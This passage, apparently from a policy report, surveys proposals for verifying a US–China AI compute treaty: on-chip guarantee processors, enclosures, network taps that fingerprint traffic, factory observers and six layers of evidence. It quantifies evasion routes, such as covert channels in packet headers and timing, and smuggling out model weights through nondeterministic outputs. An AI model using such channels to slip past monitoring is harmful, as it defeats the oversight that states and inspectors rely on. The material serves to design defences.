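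A version that only reports would avoid the problem and give no state a new power to switch off another's chips. It would depend on states finding it worthwhile to comply. A simple model in the proposal suggests that an agreement would be stable under conditions that include inspectors catching cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning an AI race at 75% or less. The model also assumes that states see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination and value winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

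A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, and let a lost race or a catastrophe be worth nothing. The expected value of cheating is then:

- 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

In this example, cheating is worth almost exactly as much as complying. If detection were slower and the cheat's chance of winning rose to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows that an inspector's speed can matter as much as the strength of the enclosure.

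### What could be built without Nvidia

A third party could build several parts of this system. This matters for China, which would not have to wait for Nvidia or trust its engineers. Petrie and Aarne compare the options.

| Part | Could a third party build it? | What still depends on the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Software that records training on the server's CPU | Yes | The security features and keys of the CPU and GPU |
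| A guarantee processor that plugs into the server | Yes | Access to the GPU's memory, which Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks |
| A network card with a guarantee processor | Yes; Amazon already fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems | Little, though cloud firms would have to adapt their networks |
| An enclosure around a tray or rack | Yes | Fuses inside the accelerator, if tampering is to destroy it |
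| New firmware for processors already on the GPU | Not in practice | The signature and much of the engineering |
| A guarantee processor on the accelerator die | No | The circuit design |

The network card is the most promising of these for existing chips. It carries the traffic between servers, and its maker would not need to know how the accelerator works. It would miss traffic that stays on NVLink inside one rack, but a single rack is too small to matter much. Even with 72 GPUs that were each five times as fast as an H100, a rack would take almost 11 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and about nine years to reach 10²⁶.

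The enclosure is harder to build. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. A larger box is easier to design, but it contains more parts that may fail, and technicians should not open it to repair them. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products had the highest American security rating for such enclosures. All four were much smaller systems, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

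Only parts of a prototype exist so far. Petrie and Aarne mention a part that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions TamperSec, a project on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, the lab expected to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and support proof-of-concept systems later.

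### Checking the people who make the checker

An open design for the guarantee processor does not prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of the chips, which is much more practical for a small chip than for an accelerator. At the false-alarm rate that Puschner and colleagues found on older chips, inspecting a processor with 100,000 standard cells would produce about 33 false alarms, compared with more than 500,000 for an H100.

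But a small processor can't check much of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, but a processor that could do this would have a far larger circuit to inspect. They also suggest field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular layout should make changes easier to spot, and a factory would struggle to sabotage a function it could not locate in advance.

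Both governments could also send observers to the factories. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes to a draft treaty, states that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Observers could count wafers there and follow the dies to packaging. Each government could record the public keys when the guarantee processors received their matching private keys, and publish its own list, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. A verifier would then compare the lists instead of relying on a certificate from Nvidia. The United States would need similar access to the plants that make Huawei's chips.

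Observers can't see a change to the impurities in a few transistors, though, or notice every swapped die. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences from design to production, finds none sufficient alone, and recommends combining several.

A third approach is to put processors from several makers in the same box, give them the same work and let the majority decide. Suppose one comes from an American company, one from a Chinese company and one from a company in Brazil. If the American processor hid a violation in Texas, the other two would outvote it. The Brazilian company would decide every dispute between the two rivals, so both would have a strong reason to bribe or hack it. Requiring all three to agree would remove that incentive but let any one of them block legitimate work.

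### Measuring from outside

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device meant to avoid the need for any processor that both sides trust. It would be installed at the edge of a data centre, on the cables to the outside world, and each side would supply the parts it relies on. An inspector would use it to check that nobody was secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

For an outgoing message, the process has four main steps:

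1. The device overwrites parts of the message's header where an operator could hide a signal. It uses random numbers that neither side can choose. Each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could also signal through their timing.
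3. The inspector's processor computes a digital fingerprint of the contents and sends only that fingerprint to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it was as declared.

The operator might fear that the inspector's processor would send out more than fingerprints. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any computing, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

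The design still has a large leak. Repeated runs of an AI model can differ slightly, and an operator could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each:

- 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

In the worst case, that is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already use it. The device also would not stop secret work inside the building, and guards would have to make sure there was no other connection. Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

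Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, a cruder method that needs even less trust in electronics. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train one model together. Inspectors would mostly have to check cables and switches. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this limit, so the states would have to revise it periodically.

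### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues compare these options within a wider scheme for checking the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They drew on 18 expert interviews and identified six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone if fully developed.

| Layer | What it requires | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Open, well-tested designs in leading chips; a way to match silicon to design | Partly in use commercially, but probably easy for a state to get around |
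| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined; software that can recognise undeclared work | Can fit some existing chips, but needs more research |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Sealed sensors; good predictions of how much power declared work should use | Can fit existing chips, but needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe ways for staff to report violations, and reasons to do so | Available with little preparation |
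| Interviews with staff | Access to the people who run the data centres | Available with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Mutual distrust affects the first layer most because the suspected designer supplies the evidence. The second and third layers rely on separate devices instead, but they also need a small computer cluster, secured by both sides, to analyse the data or repeat some of the work. If one side secretly controlled that cluster, both layers could fail at once.

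The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If they did, and each had an even chance of detecting a violation, at least one of the six would catch it 98% of the time, and at least one of the three that rely on people would catch it 88% of the time. Those three are not very independent in practice, because a small, loyal team could keep a secret from colleagues, interviewers and foreign spies alike. An engineer who reported a government project might also go to prison. Baker and colleagues list protection from state retaliation among the problems to solve, but an outside body could do little for a whistleblower who stayed in the country.

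Governments can use intelligence to look for undeclared data centres, which the technical layers cannot do because taps and guarantee processors report only on the chips that have them.

### Secrets, authority and time

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes building trust in a shared design by having experts from each side examine the other's documents and source code and question every decision. US export law would prevent Nvidia from giving Chinese experts much of this material without a licence. Publishing the guarantee processor's design would avoid most of this problem, but inspectors who took apart an accelerator would still learn about its circuits.

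Checks on how developers use the chips create further secrets to protect. Under the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, a company would have to store all the traffic it had fingerprinted for as long as the agreement required. That archive could include millions of customers' conversations and would be an obvious target for spies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suitable for road-traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. But it finds that some possible AI agreements resemble past ones that countries managed to verify.

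No organisation can currently certify a chip for both the US and Chinese governments. US and Canadian agencies issue FIPS certificates. Standards bodies can publish a message format but can't order an inspection. A treaty would need a new body to settle disputes. If Chinese inspectors found 33 oddities in a chip and American engineers called them all harmless, that body would have to decide whether to halt production, run more tests or accept the chips.

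Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to try out methods that a later treaty might need. This would test the engineering well, since location checks on thousands of chips would reveal many faults, but it might reduce trust. In the H20 dispute, Chinese officials cited an American export-control bill as a reason to suspect the chip. A joint trial on a few hundred accelerators in a third country, with keys and inspectors from both sides, would test whether both governments could trust the controls, which an export rule can't do.

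The mechanisms a treaty most needs are still years away, and Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more countries before these mechanisms are ready. Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors in large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, or until between autumn 2030 and late 2034 if Nvidia started at the end of 2026. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres to count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often replace the missing technology, and that inspections could begin immediately if both governments allowed them.
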